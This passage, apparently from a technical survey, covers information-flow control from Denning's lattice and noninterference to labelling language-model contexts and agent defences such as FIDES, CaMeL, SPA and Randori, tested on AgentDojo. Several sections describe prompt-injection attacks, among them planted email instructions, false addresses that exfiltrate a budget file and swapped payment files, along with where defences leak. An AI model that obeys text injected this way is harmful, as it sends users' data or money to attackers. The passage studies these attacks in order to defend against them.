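The assignment `y := z` can never run, because x cannot be both zero and nonzero. If the policy forbids only the flow from z to y, the program is secure, but the compiler rejects it because its text contains that assignment. Cohen's whole-number division, which always gives 0, causes a false alarm for a similar reason.

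Checking at run time does not remove the problem. Denning and Denning cite a result by Jones and Lipton that no mechanism can reject exactly the insecure executions of a program, so a designer has to choose between missing some flows and reporting some that do not happen. In their 1977 method, Denning and Denning accept false alarms to guarantee no forbidden flows between the program's variables and files.

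### Library procedures and constants

Fixed classes are a problem for general-purpose procedures, such as one that sorts a list or calculates a logarithm. The procedure has to accept data of any class, so the programmer must declare its inputs to be in the highest class, H. Its outputs depend on its inputs, so they must be in H too. Someone who sorted a list of public names would then get back a list that only users cleared for H could read.

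One option is to write a separate version for every combination of input classes, which becomes impractical when there are many. Denning and Denning prefer to restrict what the procedure may do. Its outputs must derive only from its inputs and from information in L, and it may not write to any other object outside itself. It can use temporary variables if it erases them before returning. A call with inputs a₁, …, aₘ and outputs b₁, …, bₙ is then secure if

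A₁ ⊕ … ⊕ Aₘ → B₁ ⊗ … ⊗ Bₙ

If the call is inside a conditional, the class of the condition must also be able to flow into every output. A function that returns one value is simpler, because the compiler can treat it as an ordinary expression and give the result the join of its inputs. A sorted list of names is then public, and a sorted list of salaries is confidential. Filament applies the same idea to ordinary Rust functions that don't handle labels. Its `fcall!` construct passes labelled values to the function and attaches the label to the result.

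The restriction on other sources is essential because, if a procedure also consulted a confidential price list, the join of its input classes would be too low for the result. For such a procedure, Denning and Denning allow the programmer to declare an output class higher than the input classes.

Constants are safe because they carry no information about any variable. Assigning 99 to x reveals nothing about a confidential y, even if y happens to be 99. If someone has learned that y is 99, the policy should have restricted the flow from y through which they learned it. Applying the library rule to a language model would mean treating its weights, the numbers fixed by training, as constants in L.

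### Noninterference

The 1977 theorem depends on what counts as a flow. Denning defined a flow as one piece of data affecting another, but neither she nor the 1977 paper defined "affecting" mathematically. The theorem shows that the compiler checks every flow on the paper's list of explicit and implicit flows, but not that the list includes every way one variable can affect another. *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis* (Volpano, Smith and Irvine, 1996) describes the original arguments as only intuitive. *Reconciling Shannon and Scott with a Lattice of Computable Information* (Hunt, Sands and Stucki, 2023) notes that without a formal definition of flow, the analysis could not come with a proof about what programs do.

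The missing definition came from work on whole computer systems. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, consider a machine that receives commands from several users and shows each of them some output. One group of users does not interfere with another if what the first group does has no effect on what the second can see. To make this exact, take any sequence of commands w and delete all the commands from group G, leaving a shorter sequence w′. Group G does not interfere with group G′ if, for every w and every user u in G′,

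output to u after w = output to u after w′

For example, suppose that no one's commands to create, change or delete a file are allowed to interfere with Harry. If the file did not exist at the start, the system must always report to Harry that it does not exist, whatever anyone else has done.

This definition compares outputs without referring to labels or paths. Goguen and Meseguer criticise information-flow methods for chaining possible flows and leaving the analyst with many cases that cannot occur. Their relation also need not be transitive. Unlike Denning's lattice, it can express a policy that lets Tom's actions affect Dick and Dick's affect Harry but forbids Tom's from affecting Harry.

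Volpano and colleagues adapted the idea to programs. A program satisfies noninterference if any two runs that start with the same low values, whatever their high values, also end with the same low values when both finish. If x is high and y is low, the program at the start of this section violates noninterference because y can end as 0 in one run and 1 in the other. The program with the impossible assignment satisfies noninterference, even though the compiler rejects it.

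The compiler's checks were then rewritten as a type system. Most programming languages use types to prevent errors such as adding a number to a name, but in this system the types are security classes. An expression of type τ reads only variables of class τ or lower, and a command of type τ writes only to variables of class τ or higher. A conditional is acceptable if its condition and its branches can share a type. The system can treat a low condition as high, since that only makes the rules stricter, but it cannot treat a high condition as low.

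The proof that every accepted program satisfies noninterference compares the two runs step by step. An assignment to a low variable reads only low variables, which are equal in both runs, so it stores the same value in both. A low `if` condition also reads only low variables, so both runs take the same branch. If the condition is high, the runs may take different branches, but neither branch can write to a low variable, so the low values remain equal. The same reasoning applies to loops.

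Earlier attempts at a proof compared the compiler's analysis with a machine that attaches a class to every value as the program runs. Volpano and colleagues object that this shows only that the two methods agree, and that the machine's labels might also be wrong. The labels are wrong for Fenton's program, for example. A proof based on noninterference instead compares the analysis with the actual values that a program produces.

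The proof can also justify a more lenient rule. Suppose a program branches on a high variable x, and each branch creates a temporary low variable y, set to 1 in one branch and 0 in the other. Information has flowed from high to low, so Denning's rule would reject the program. But the flow is harmless, because y disappears when the branch ends and the type system already prevents either branch from writing to low variables outside it. The proof shows that the compiler can accept the program.

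The guarantee covers only the final values of runs that finish, in a language without random choices. A program with random outputs needs a definition that compares probabilities. A loop that runs forever when a secret is nonzero satisfies noninterference, but anyone who can see whether the program finishes learns whether the secret is zero. Running time can also reveal secrets. Smith describes a program that performs the same number of steps for every value of a secret but took twice as long on one computer when the secret was 0, because its data no longer fit in the processor's fast memory.

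### The need for visible branches and assignments

All of these methods require information about what a program might have done. A monitor that observes only the steps a program takes cannot determine what the other branch would have changed, so it must rely on coarse approximations, as Bichhawat and colleagues explain. Denning's repair for Fenton's program works because the compiler can read the assignment in the untaken branch. According to Smith, even a program's machine instructions are harder to analyze than its source text.

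The software around a language model usually has program text that this kind of analysis can examine. Suppose a program asks a model whether a medical report shows an infection, stores the reply in `answer`, and then runs `if answer = "yes" then notify := true`. If `answer` has the same security class as the report, the ordinary rule for conditionals detects the implicit flow from the report to `notify`.

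This analysis is of little help when a generative model decides what to answer. An instruction such as "answer yes if the patient has a fever" is part of the model's input, so the compiler has no `if` statement to check. The network's own code performs much the same arithmetic for every request, so certifying it line by line would only give the answer the cautious label, the join of everything in the context.

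## Combining the labels of everything a model reads

Denning's join rule needs a list of a function's inputs but no knowledge of what the function does with them. A system can therefore treat a whole model call as one function of its context. If the context contains texts d₁, …, dₙ with classes D₁, …, Dₙ, the class of the output is

D₁ ⊕ D₂ ⊕ … ⊕ Dₙ

The combined label has to cover everything the model reads, including documents, the developer's instructions, the descriptions of the tools and the earlier messages in the conversation. The random numbers that the software uses to pick tokens reveal nothing about the documents, so they belong in the lowest class. The model's weights also belong in that class if nothing confidential went into its training.

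### An assistant with three sources

Suppose an employee asks an assistant to prepare for a meeting with a customer. The assistant reads the customer's public website, an internal note about prices and a confidential record of the customer's debts. Confidentiality has three levels here (public, internal and confidential), and integrity has two (trusted and untrusted). The developer's and user's messages start as public and trusted, the default Costa and colleagues also use.

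| Text added to the context | Its own label | Label of the whole context |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and request | public, trusted | public, trusted |
| Customer's website | public, untrusted | public, untrusted |
| Internal note | internal, trusted | internal, untrusted |
| Confidential record | confidential, trusted | confidential, untrusted |

Anything the assistant writes next is confidential and untrusted, even if it only repeats the customer's opening hours from the website. The surrounding software must not publish it or let it trigger an action that requires trusted input, such as a payment.

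The order in which the assistant reads the three sources does not affect the final label, but it does affect what the assistant can do along the way. A reply it writes after reading only the website is public, because text it reads later cannot have influenced that reply. The assistant can therefore answer a question on a public forum before it opens the debt record, but not after.

Costa and colleagues also describe labels that list a document's permitted readers. The join of two such labels is the intersection of their lists. If A, B and C may read the note and B, C and D may read the record, only B and C may read an answer based on both. If an assistant opens only documents its user may read, the user always stays on the list. But after the assistant has read enough documents, the user may be the only person left on it, and the assistant then cannot send its answer to anyone else.

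A simplified version of the rule is already in commercial use. According to Microsoft, its Copilot assistant gives new documents the highest-priority label among their source files. For example, a proposal that draws on a Highly Confidential financial analysis and a Confidential brief on competitors is labeled Highly Confidential. If Copilot cannot apply the inherited label, it does not add the content.

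Because the labels form a single priority list, Copilot's rule matches the join only when one label is stricter than the other in every respect. If one file is restricted to the finance team and another to the legal team, the join would admit only people who belong to both teams, but Copilot applies only one of the restrictions. Copilot also does not recognise the labels on Teams meetings and chats, so text from a confidential chat does not affect the result's label.

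### Why paraphrase does not defeat the rule

A Finnish translation of the debt record is as confidential as the original, because the system assigns the label based on the inputs, without examining the wording. The same holds for integrity. *SPA* notes that an attacker cannot use a model to "launder" hostile text into a trusted value, since anything the model produces from that text is still untrusted.

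The rule is provably sound for a single call. Suppose two runs have the same public data but different debt records. If the call's output is public, every text in its context must have been public, so the context was identical in both runs. Each possible output therefore had the same probability in both runs, and the output reveals nothing about the debt record. The proof's only assumption about the model is that its output depends on nothing but its context and chance.

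Garby and colleagues also compare the probabilities of outputs in their proof for whole programs, because a model can give different answers to the same context even when no secret has changed.

The proof fails if text enters the context without its proper label. For example, an assistant's memory feature might insert facts from earlier conversations. If one of those facts came from a confidential document and the software treats it as public, every label computed from it may be too low.

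### Every token can affect every later one

The rule is expensive because it has to cover every influence that the context could have. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, text at one position affects later positions through a mechanism called attention. At each position, the network computes a score s for that position and every earlier one, and converts the scores into weights:

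weight of position i = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₜ))

Here t is the current position. The network combines information from these positions in proportion to their weights, and repeats this over many layers. Since the exponential of a number is always positive, no weight in this formula is exactly zero. Some models have layers that use only a window of recent tokens, but information can still move from one window to the next through successive layers.

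Xu and colleagues prove that a small change to one part of the context can affect a transformer's output only through attention. If every attention route from a document to the output had a weight of zero, a system would have some grounds for dropping the document's label, but ordinary attention does not produce such zeros. Xu and colleagues also prove that text that receives very little attention can still decide the output, so there is no threshold below which a system can safely ignore an input.

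Labelling the answer word by word would not help either, because the first word depends on the whole context and each later word depends on the first.

### No branch to leave

In Fenton's Data Mark Machine, the program-counter label rises when a program enters a branch that depends on a secret and falls when the program leaves it. In a conversation with a model, the label cannot fall in the same way, because once the debt record is in the context, the model reads it again in every later call.

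The nearest equivalent among the early systems is Rotenberg's Privacy Restriction Processor. As Denning describes it, a process's class was the join of the classes of everything it had read, and this class never fell. Recent agent software has similar designs. *Language-Based Agent Control* uses a "current label" that sums up all the data observed so far. *Flowsh*, a command shell for agents, keeps one label for everything that happens while a command runs, and when the command finishes, it applies that label to the printed output and every file the command created or changed.

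A label that never falls can rise only a limited number of times. It can rise at most once with two classes, and at most n times with n independent categories. Once it reaches the top, every later output has the top label, so the labels no longer distinguish one output from another.

A program can escape the combined label by discarding the context. Garby and colleagues' language provides two ways to do this: temporary copies, as in the postcode example, and a command, `clear`, that empties the conversation. Clearing also removes the user's earlier requests and everything the assistant has learned. Asking the model for a summary first and carrying it into the new conversation does not help, because the summary has the label of the old context.

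### Outputs that return as inputs

An agent adds its own responses and the results of any tools it uses to the conversation. Costa and colleagues label a tool's result with the join of the labels of the request, its arguments and all the data the tool may have read. If the assistant in the example now looks up a public holiday in the company calendar, the result is labelled confidential because the request came from a confidential context.

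This can block simple tasks. Costa and colleagues consider a user who asks an agent to read the top three emails in a mailbox and send them to someone as a Slack message. The agent should call the same tools whatever the emails contain. But a basic agent reads the emails into its context before it requests the Slack message, so the request becomes untrusted. A policy that permits only trusted requests then blocks it, even if none of the emails contains an attack. Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, avoids this by keeping the emails out of the context, as CaMeL does.

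Labels also spread through saved files. *Flowsh* keeps each file's label after a session ends, since otherwise an agent could remove a label by writing a file and reading it back later. Suppose an agent reads the debt record on Monday and then saves a list of meeting times, which is labeled confidential. When the agent opens the list on Tuesday, the new conversation becomes confidential too, even though the agent has not read the debt record that day.

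File names can also carry information, so *Flowsh* gives each directory a single label for all the names created in it. This label is the join of the names' individual labels, so one confidential name makes the whole listing confidential.

### How quickly label creep sets in

Even a small share of confidential documents can make most outputs confidential. If 5% of an organisation's documents are confidential and the rest are public, the probability that an assistant reading n independently chosen documents has an entirely public context is 0.95ⁿ.

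| Documents in the context | Probability that all are public |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 36% |
| 50 | 8% |

With 20 documents, the output is labeled confidential about 64% of the time. If each answer drew on only one of the 20, chosen at random, 5% of the answers would contain anything from a confidential document. Another 59% would be labeled confidential even though they contained nothing from one.

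Tracking integrity as well makes this worse. If 10% of documents are also untrusted, independently of whether they are confidential, only about 4% of 20-document contexts are both public and trusted.

An assistant working on one project tends to read related files, which often have the same label. This calculation assumes that documents are independent, so it probably overestimates how many contexts contain confidential documents. For integrity, it can underestimate how many contexts are untrusted, because an attacker can make a context untrusted by planting one web page or email.

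### A simulation of label creep among several agents

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a better arrangement of agents can limit label creep. The November 2026 simulation tracked how labels would spread through a network of agents under the join rule, without running a language model.

Each simulated task was a set of tool calls, some of which needed the results of others. The researchers generated these dependencies at random and divided the calls among the agents. They marked some calls as introducing high data and the rest as low. An agent that received high data stayed high for the rest of the task, even if it only passed the data on.

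They compared several networks. In a mesh, every agent can contact every other agent directly. In a ring, each agent has two neighbours. In a star, a central orchestrator relays messages, and in a hierarchy, managers and a supervisor relay them. They also included five random networks and, for each task, an ideal baseline that linked only the agents that had to exchange results.

The arrangement of the agents affects how far a high label spreads. Suppose one agent reads a salary file and sends the figures to another. In a mesh, only these two agents become high, but in a star the orchestrator relays the figures, so it becomes high too, as does every agent it later sends information to.

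The researchers used two measures:

utility loss = tool calls that introduce high data or run under a high label / all tool calls

excess loss = utility loss in a network − utility loss in the baseline for the same task

In the main comparison, five agents carried out tasks of 20 calls. When four of the calls introduced high data, the excess loss was about 5 percentage points for the star, 4 for the hierarchy and 3 for the ring. The mesh did as well as the baseline. In a separate test with one high call per task, the excess loss grew with task length.

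Loss was lower in denser networks, meaning those with a larger share of the possible links. The rank correlation between density and loss was −0.96, where −1 would mean that a denser network always had lower loss. The figure comes from only nine networks, but it fits the explanation about relays, since messages pass through fewer relays in a dense network.

Adding agents also reduced the loss, because each agent has a separate context. However, a mesh of 5 agents has 10 links and a mesh of 20 has 190, and Gregory and colleagues measure the burden of monitoring the system by the number of links. Giving the high calls to the same few agents, such as a dedicated banking agent, reduced the loss without adding links.

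None of these designs eliminated the loss. Even the baseline, which has no unnecessary relays, let high labels spread to other calls. Gregory and colleagues conclude that design alone cannot prevent the loss and that systems will also need declassification, the deliberate lowering of labels.

Their measure counts the calls that introduce high data, so with four such calls out of 20, the loss is always at least 20%. The differences of 3 to 5 points between networks are therefore fairly small. The measure also counts every call that runs under a high label, whether or not a policy would block it. It treats reading another internal file, which may be harmless, the same as sending an email to a customer, which may not be. The results therefore show how far labels spread in random tasks, but not how many real tasks would fail.

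### Computing lower labels remains an open problem

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "flow arithmetic" for computing a result's label from the labels of its inputs, and calls it an open challenge for language models. The paper argues that a system can currently only assume that the output has the union of all the input labels. This leads to "label explosion", in which every piece of data ends up with every label and tracking them serves no purpose. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a 2026 paper by several of the same researchers, maintains this view.

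In their survey of agent security, Kim and colleagues similarly warn that label creep could make agents unusable unless someone devises safe, automatic rules for lowering labels. Some methods already track influence more precisely by running the model with and without a particular input, but the extra runs make them slow.

The join of the labels of everything a model reads is always a safe label for its answer. Finding a lower label that is also safe is difficult when no program text shows which documents the answer used.

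Labels can cover larger or smaller pieces of the context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests dividing it at the boundaries between messages or, for an agent that browses the web, by the site each text came from. Costa and colleagues label individual fields in a tool's result, so an email's date and body can have different labels. These finer labels help a system decide what to put in the context, but once the model has read several fields together, its output gets their combined label under the join rule.

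*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes three lines of research: measuring how much information an output carries about each input, changing or removing inputs to see their effect, and analysing the model's internal workings. Each would depend on how a particular model behaves, so developers would have to repeat the work for a new model.

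## Keeping labelled data out of the model's context

Under the join rule, one untrusted email in a model's context makes everything the model writes afterwards untrusted. Several research groups keep this rule and change the surrounding program so that the email never reaches the model that chooses the agent's actions. Most of their designs build on the dual-LLM pattern, which Simon Willison described in 2023. A privileged model plans the task and requests tools without reading untrusted text. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads that text and can answer questions about it.

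### FIDES: sending a file to an address from an email

Suppose an employee asks an agent to find the accountant's new address in her latest email and send the budget file there. Only the finance department may read the budget. The body of the email is untrusted, since anyone can write to the employee.

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, checks each tool result before adding it to the conversation. If part of the result has a label that would raise the conversation's label, FIDES stores that part in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. FIDES adds the rest to the conversation.

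With FIDES's operations, the task could run as follows. Names that begin with # stand for hidden values.

| Step | Request from the planning model | Stored as | Label of the stored value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read_emails(number=1)` | #email | untrusted |
| 2 | `query_llm("Which address does she give?", #email)` | #address | untrusted |
| 3 | `read_file("budget")` | #budget | trusted, finance department only |
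| 4 | `send_email(to=#address, attachment=#budget)` | | |

The conversation stays public and trusted because it contains only the request, the tool descriptions and the names of three variables. In step 2, `query_llm` passes the email to the quarantined model. If the email contains an instruction to forward the employee's mailbox, the quarantined model may follow it, but the worst it can do is give a wrong answer. FIDES labels the answer with the join of the conversation's label and the email's label, so #address is untrusted.

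In step 4, FIDES replaces the names with the stored values and checks the call before running it. The decision to send an email has the label of the conversation, which is trusted, while each argument keeps its own label. The result depends on the policy for `send_email`:

| Policy | Result |
|---|---|
| The call and all its arguments must be trusted | FIDES blocks the email, because the address is untrusted |
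| Every recipient must be allowed to read the data | FIDES sends the budget only if the address belongs to the finance department |
| The call must be trusted, whatever its arguments | FIDES sends the budget to any address the email gives |

In their tests, Costa and colleagues let the agent send an email if the email met either the second or the third policy. An attacker who sent a convincing email with a false address would therefore receive the budget. This attack needs no hidden instruction, since the agent does what the employee asked. FIDES prevents the attacker's email from changing the plan, but protecting the values the plan uses requires a stricter policy. The strictest policy in the table would also block an honest accountant's address.

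A policy can set different rules for each argument of a call. For example, it can require a trusted recipient but allow a message based on a web search. This would suit an employee who names the recipient and asks for a summary of a web page.

### Plans that come before the data

FIDES calls the planning model again after every tool call. In CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and others presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), the privileged model instead writes a program for the whole task before the agent reads any untrusted data. For the budget task, this program could contain the same four calls as the FIDES trace. An interpreter runs the calls and passes the email to the quarantined model without showing the privileged model any of the values.

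CaMeL attaches more detail to each value than a label such as "untrusted". As *SPA* describes it, CaMeL records where the value came from and who may receive it, and each tool has its own policy for using these records. For instance, a policy for `send_email` could require the address to come from the company's directory. These policies can make finer distinctions than a comparison of two classes, but the protection depends on someone writing every policy correctly.

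CaMeL's interpreter also tracks control flow incompletely. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, the July version of their paper on the LLMbda calculus, find that the interpreter raises a variable's label only on the branch the program takes. Fenton's short program exposed the same fault in the 1970s. In their example, a variable labelled public ends up recording whether a customer's bank balance exceeds a threshold. The program can then leak this information by emailing an attacker only if the variable is true. An attacker would have difficulty getting the privileged model to write this code, because the model writes its program without seeing untrusted text. Still, CaMeL's labels do not guarantee confidentiality for every program it can run.

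*SPA* avoids this problem by checking the whole plan in advance, much as Denning and Denning's compiler checks a program. The planning model writes the plan in a small language with six kinds of step: retrieving a stored result, calling a tool, querying the quarantined model, showing something to the user, choosing between branches and repeating steps. The language does not allow arithmetic or user-defined functions, so the text of the plan shows which values each step uses.

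*SPA*'s checker works out the labels of the plan's values, taking implicit flows into account. If any call would break a tool's policy, *SPA* abandons the request before running anything. It does not prompt the planning model for another plan, because the model could then keep revising an unsafe plan until the checker accepted it.

The system also extends this protection to later requests. Suppose the employee asks the agent for the accountant's address on Monday, then on Tuesday asks it to send the budget to the address it found. *SPA* stores the address with its label and a description that the planning model wrote on Monday, before the agent read the email. On Tuesday the planning model receives only the description and the type of data, which are enough to find the right item. When the plan retrieves the address, it also retrieves the original label. If `send_email` requires trusted arguments,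 *SPA* rejects Tuesday's plan.

### AgentDojo: completed tasks and blocked attacks

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) created *AgentDojo*, a benchmark that measures whether an agent can do useful work while attackers try to redirect it. It simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. The original version has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or booking a hotel. It also has attack tasks, such as sending money to the attacker's account, whose instructions are hidden in emails, files or web pages that the agent reads. Pairing the two kinds of task within each environment gives 629 security tests.

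For each task, a short program checks the agent's answer and the state of the simulated accounts. *AgentDojo* does not use a language model as the judge because a successful injection might deceive it too. The benchmark measures how many user tasks the agent completes correctly with and without attacks, and how often the attacker succeeds. In the first tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's task even when they tried.

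The table below gives results for four systems. Garby and colleagues wrote the Randori agent in the LLMbda calculus and also ran the CaMeL tests shown here. Task success is for runs without attacks.

| System | Model | Environments | Task success without policy checks | Task success with checks | Successful attacks with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | GPT-4o | all four | 61% | 50% | 0 |
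| FIDES | o1 | all four | 78% | 61% | not reported |
| *SPA* | gpt-5.4-nano | all four | 53% | 28% | 0 of 949 |
| CaMeL | GPT-5.2 | banking | 67% | 38% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL | MiMo-v2.5 | banking | 71% | 38% | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | banking | not reported | 75% | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | banking | not reported | 75% | 0 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | banking | not reported | 65% | 0 of 432 |

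The FIDES percentages are averages over the four environments, and the CaMeL attack counts include only runs that finished. *SPA* used a later version of the benchmark with more attacks. The models and policies also differ, so the table is not a ranking of the systems.

The policy checks reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. With GPT-4o and no protection, a basic agent completed 84% of tasks but let 152 attacks succeed. With policy checks, the same agent blocked every attack but completed 42% of tasks. FIDES raised this to 50% by hiding untrusted data. The gap was wider with o1, where FIDES completed 61% and the basic agent with policy checks completed 44%. GPT-4o often confused variable names or failed to use the quarantined model when it should have.

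*SPA* completed about half as many tasks with the checks on. The checker stopped around 53% of runs, usually because the plan passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted data. On a version of the benchmark that spreads each task over several requests, the checks reduced task success from 61% to 33%.

The zeros for successful attacks need qualification. *AgentDojo* originally recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with checks, which Costa and colleagues discounted after reviewing them by hand. They also labelled a field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so their labels matched the attacks exactly. A company labelling its own mailboxes would not know in advance which fields attackers would use.

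Some attacks also never test the labels. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 banking pairs, the attack needs a tool call or file that would not appear in a plan for the user's task. For example, if the user asks only for a summary of recent payments, the plan does not include a transfer. Fixing the plan in advance therefore stops most of the attacks, and only the remaining 47 pairs can test the policy checks.

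### Explicit secrecy and noninterference

Because a benchmark tests only the attacks it contains, Costa and colleagues also prove that tracking labels through an agent's tool calls can enforce explicit secrecy. This property covers the data the calls carry, but not the information revealed by the agent's choice of calls.

To define it, let d₁ and d₂ be two possible states of the data that the tools can read and write. They contain the same public data but may contain different secrets, which is written d₁ =ʟ d₂. Suppose an agent that starts from d₁ makes a certain series of calls, and let g be the combined effect of those calls on the data. Explicit secrecy requires that, for every such d₂,

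g(d₁) =ʟ g(d₂)

The definition requires that the same calls with different secrets leave the same public data, but it does not require the agent to make the same calls when the secrets differ. For example, an agent might read a medical test result and book a specialist appointment only if the result is positive. Even if the booking request contains nothing from the result, anyone who sees the request can guess the result.

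Costa and colleagues chose this weaker property because full noninterference would in practice stop an agent from writing public data after reading a secret. Systems that track data in web browsers and on mobile phones make the same compromise. Garby and colleagues object that explicit secrecy protects least where a program can easily turn data into decisions, because the program can then leak a secret efficiently through its choices. FIDES's proof also assumes that a model always gives the same response to the same context.

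The LLMbda calculus uses a program-counter label to track whether a program's choices depend on secret data. Suppose a program adds the message "Set x = true" to a public conversation only if a secret is true. When the program tries to add the message, the interpreter stops it, because the decision has a secret label and the conversation has a public one. Otherwise the program could query the model for the value of x and recover the secret from a conversation still labelled public.

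The central theorem about the calculus is termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. Under this theorem, if two starting points differ only in data that an observer may not see, the observer's possible results have the same probabilities, apart from differences that unfinished runs could explain. A run that a policy check stops also counts as unfinished.

In symbols, C is a conversation, e is a program and m is the highest label the observer may see. C₀ ∼ₘ C₁ means that two conversations look the same to this observer, and the same notation applies to programs. ⟦pc ⊢ C, e⟧ₘ gives the probability of each result the observer can distinguish, starting with program-counter label pc. For every m, the theorem states:

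if C₀ ∼ₘ C₁ and e₀ ∼ₘ e₁, then ⟦pc ⊢ C₀, e₀⟧ₘ ⌣ ⟦pc ⊢ C₁, e₁⟧ₘ

The symbol ⌣ means "is compatible with". The probabilities in each distribution can add up to less than 1, because some runs may never finish. Two distributions μ and ν are compatible if some ω, whose probabilities also add up to at most 1, is at least as large as both for every result:

μ ⌣ ν if there is an ω with μ ≤ ω and ν ≤ ω

For example, suppose a program gives these results for two values of a secret:

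| Secret | "Yes" | "No" | Does not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Across the two secrets, the larger probability of "yes" is 0.5, and so is the larger probability of "no". They add up to 1, so the distributions are compatible. If the unfinished runs had ended with "no" for secret 0 and "yes" for secret 1, both distributions would have been half "yes" and half "no".

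If every run finishes, the two distributions must be identical. Garby and colleagues also prove a limit on how far they can differ when some runs do not finish:

½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)| ≤ (probability that μ does not finish + probability that ν does not finish) / 2

Here q ranges over the results the observer can distinguish. In the example, both sides equal 0.15.

The proof constructs the ω required by the definition from the results of a modified interpreter. This interpreter skips a computation as soon as its label becomes too high for the observer, and returns an empty value instead. Skipping can only make a program more likely to finish, so each visible result keeps at least its original probability. The probabilities are also the same for both starting points, because the interpreter skips the computations that depend on the hidden differences.

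Costa and colleagues' proof applies to one kind of agent loop, whereas this theorem applies to every program in the calculus. A further theorem covers endorsement, a deliberate decision to treat untrusted data as trusted. It shows that endorsement cannot reveal secrets to an observer not allowed to see them. Endorsement can still let an attacker influence a trusted action. Both results depend on developers labelling the data sources correctly and placing checks on the sensitive tools.

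### When the next step depends on untrusted text

All these systems still use the join rule to label a model's answer, so in the budget example the address is as untrusted as the email, even if the quarantined model copied it correctly.

This matters less when the agent can choose its actions without seeing the answer. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if one series of tool calls and one final response solve it whatever the data is. The budget task qualifies because its calls can refer to hidden values by name. Costa and colleagues classify 26 of the 97 *AgentDojo* tasks as needing only such references, and another 51 as also needing a quarantined model to read something. In the remaining 20, which include nearly half of the banking and Slack tasks, the agent needs the contents of some data before it can choose its next step.

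For example, the employee might ask the agent to do whatever the accountant requests in her latest email. FIDES lets the planning model open the variable and read the email, but the conversation then becomes untrusted, and policies that require a trusted context block actions such as payments. Costa and colleagues say that most of FIDES's failures with GPT-4o were intended, including many in banking tasks that required the agent to follow instructions in a file.

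A few tasks succeeded only because the agent guessed. In one, a user asked FIDES to change their password if it found a suspicious transaction. The planning model had access to the amounts and dates, but the descriptions were hidden from it. It flagged a large payment as suspicious and changed the password. The policy allowed the change because the conversation was still trusted.

Writing the possible actions into the plan in advance only partly helps. A plan can include the rule "if the email asks for a meeting, add it to the calendar", but the condition depends on an untrusted email. Under *SPA*'s rules, adding the meeting then counts as an untrusted action, and *SPA* rejects the plan if the calendar requires trusted input. The planning model also has to include a rule for every request the email might contain.

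A program that covered every possible request would let the attacker choose the action. One banking task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With the policy checks off, CaMeL wrote a program that could run any of its tools, depending on what the file said. An attacker who controlled the file could choose the tool, even though the privileged model had never read the file. Garby and colleagues recorded two successful attacks of this kind. The four attacks that succeeded against *SPA* without checks all involved the same task.

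One response from the designers is to show the planning model a very restricted answer. FIDES can query the quarantined model about whether the email requests a meeting, allow only "yes" or "no", and pass the result to the planning model. A policy can accept this because a single bit is unlikely to convey a hidden instruction. FIDES can then extract the meeting details into another variable without showing them to the planning model. Costa and colleagues left such restricted answers out of their *AgentDojo* tests because most of the tasks did not need them.

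Operating a computer through its screen may require many such questions. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that FIDES's planning model gets no information about the screen if every output is hidden, so the paper describes a variant that lets the model check yes-or-no facts about it. Unlimited checks would eventually reveal everything on the screen, so the variant caps their number.

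*APPA* (2026) uses an ordinary single agent and opens an isolated branch of the conversation only when a task needs it, instead of permanently dividing every task between two models. Isolation confines the text that the branch reads, but it does not undo anything the branch has already done outside the agent, such as sending a message.

Randori relies on endorsement. Its planning model may include endorsements in the program it writes, before it receives any real untrusted data. If a user asks it to find a friend's bank details on a website and send $50, the program can read the details, endorse them and pass them to the payment tool. Randori first tests the program on an artificial copy of the environment, whose responses are trusted, so it can correct mistakes without real untrusted data influencing the corrections.

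Without endorsement, Randori's task success fell from 75% to 63% with Qwen3.7-plus and from 65% to 54% with MiMo-v2.5. But endorsement also enabled the only two successful attacks on Randori. In both, the user asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Garby and colleagues consider this outside the scope of information flow control, because the user had authorized a payment based on the file's instructions. The only label-based defence would be to stop the agent from using the file, which would also prevent the legitimate payment.

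In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), who include several of FIDES's designers, let the user decide whether to endorse data. Their agent, Prudentia, runs on top of FIDES. It gives the planning model information about the labels and policies, and requires the model to explain why it needs to open a variable and what it plans to do next. If the model needs to read untrusted data, it can either ask the user to endorse the data or continue in an untrusted context.

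If a legitimate email lists ten jobs that each require a trusted action, an agent that reads it without endorsement has to ask the user to approve all ten separately. The user can instead endorse the email once, and the agent can then do all ten without asking again. Kolluri and colleagues offer no such option for confidentiality. The user approves each release of private data separately, because whether the agent should release it depends on the recipient and purpose.

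They also argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to information flow control because they allowed a protected agent no human help, but let an unprotected one take actions that a real product would ask the user to approve. They therefore count the approvals an agent needs as well as the tasks it completes. On *AgentDojo*, Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES, and its completion rate without any approvals was up to 9% higher.

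These measurements come from runs without attacks and assume that the user would approve every blocked action in a successful run. They show that Prudentia asks fewer questions, but they don't test whether users would notice an injection in an email before endorsing it. A mistaken endorsement could be more damaging than a mistaken approval, since it lets the email influence every later action that requires a trusted context.

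## Whether data propagates, and how much

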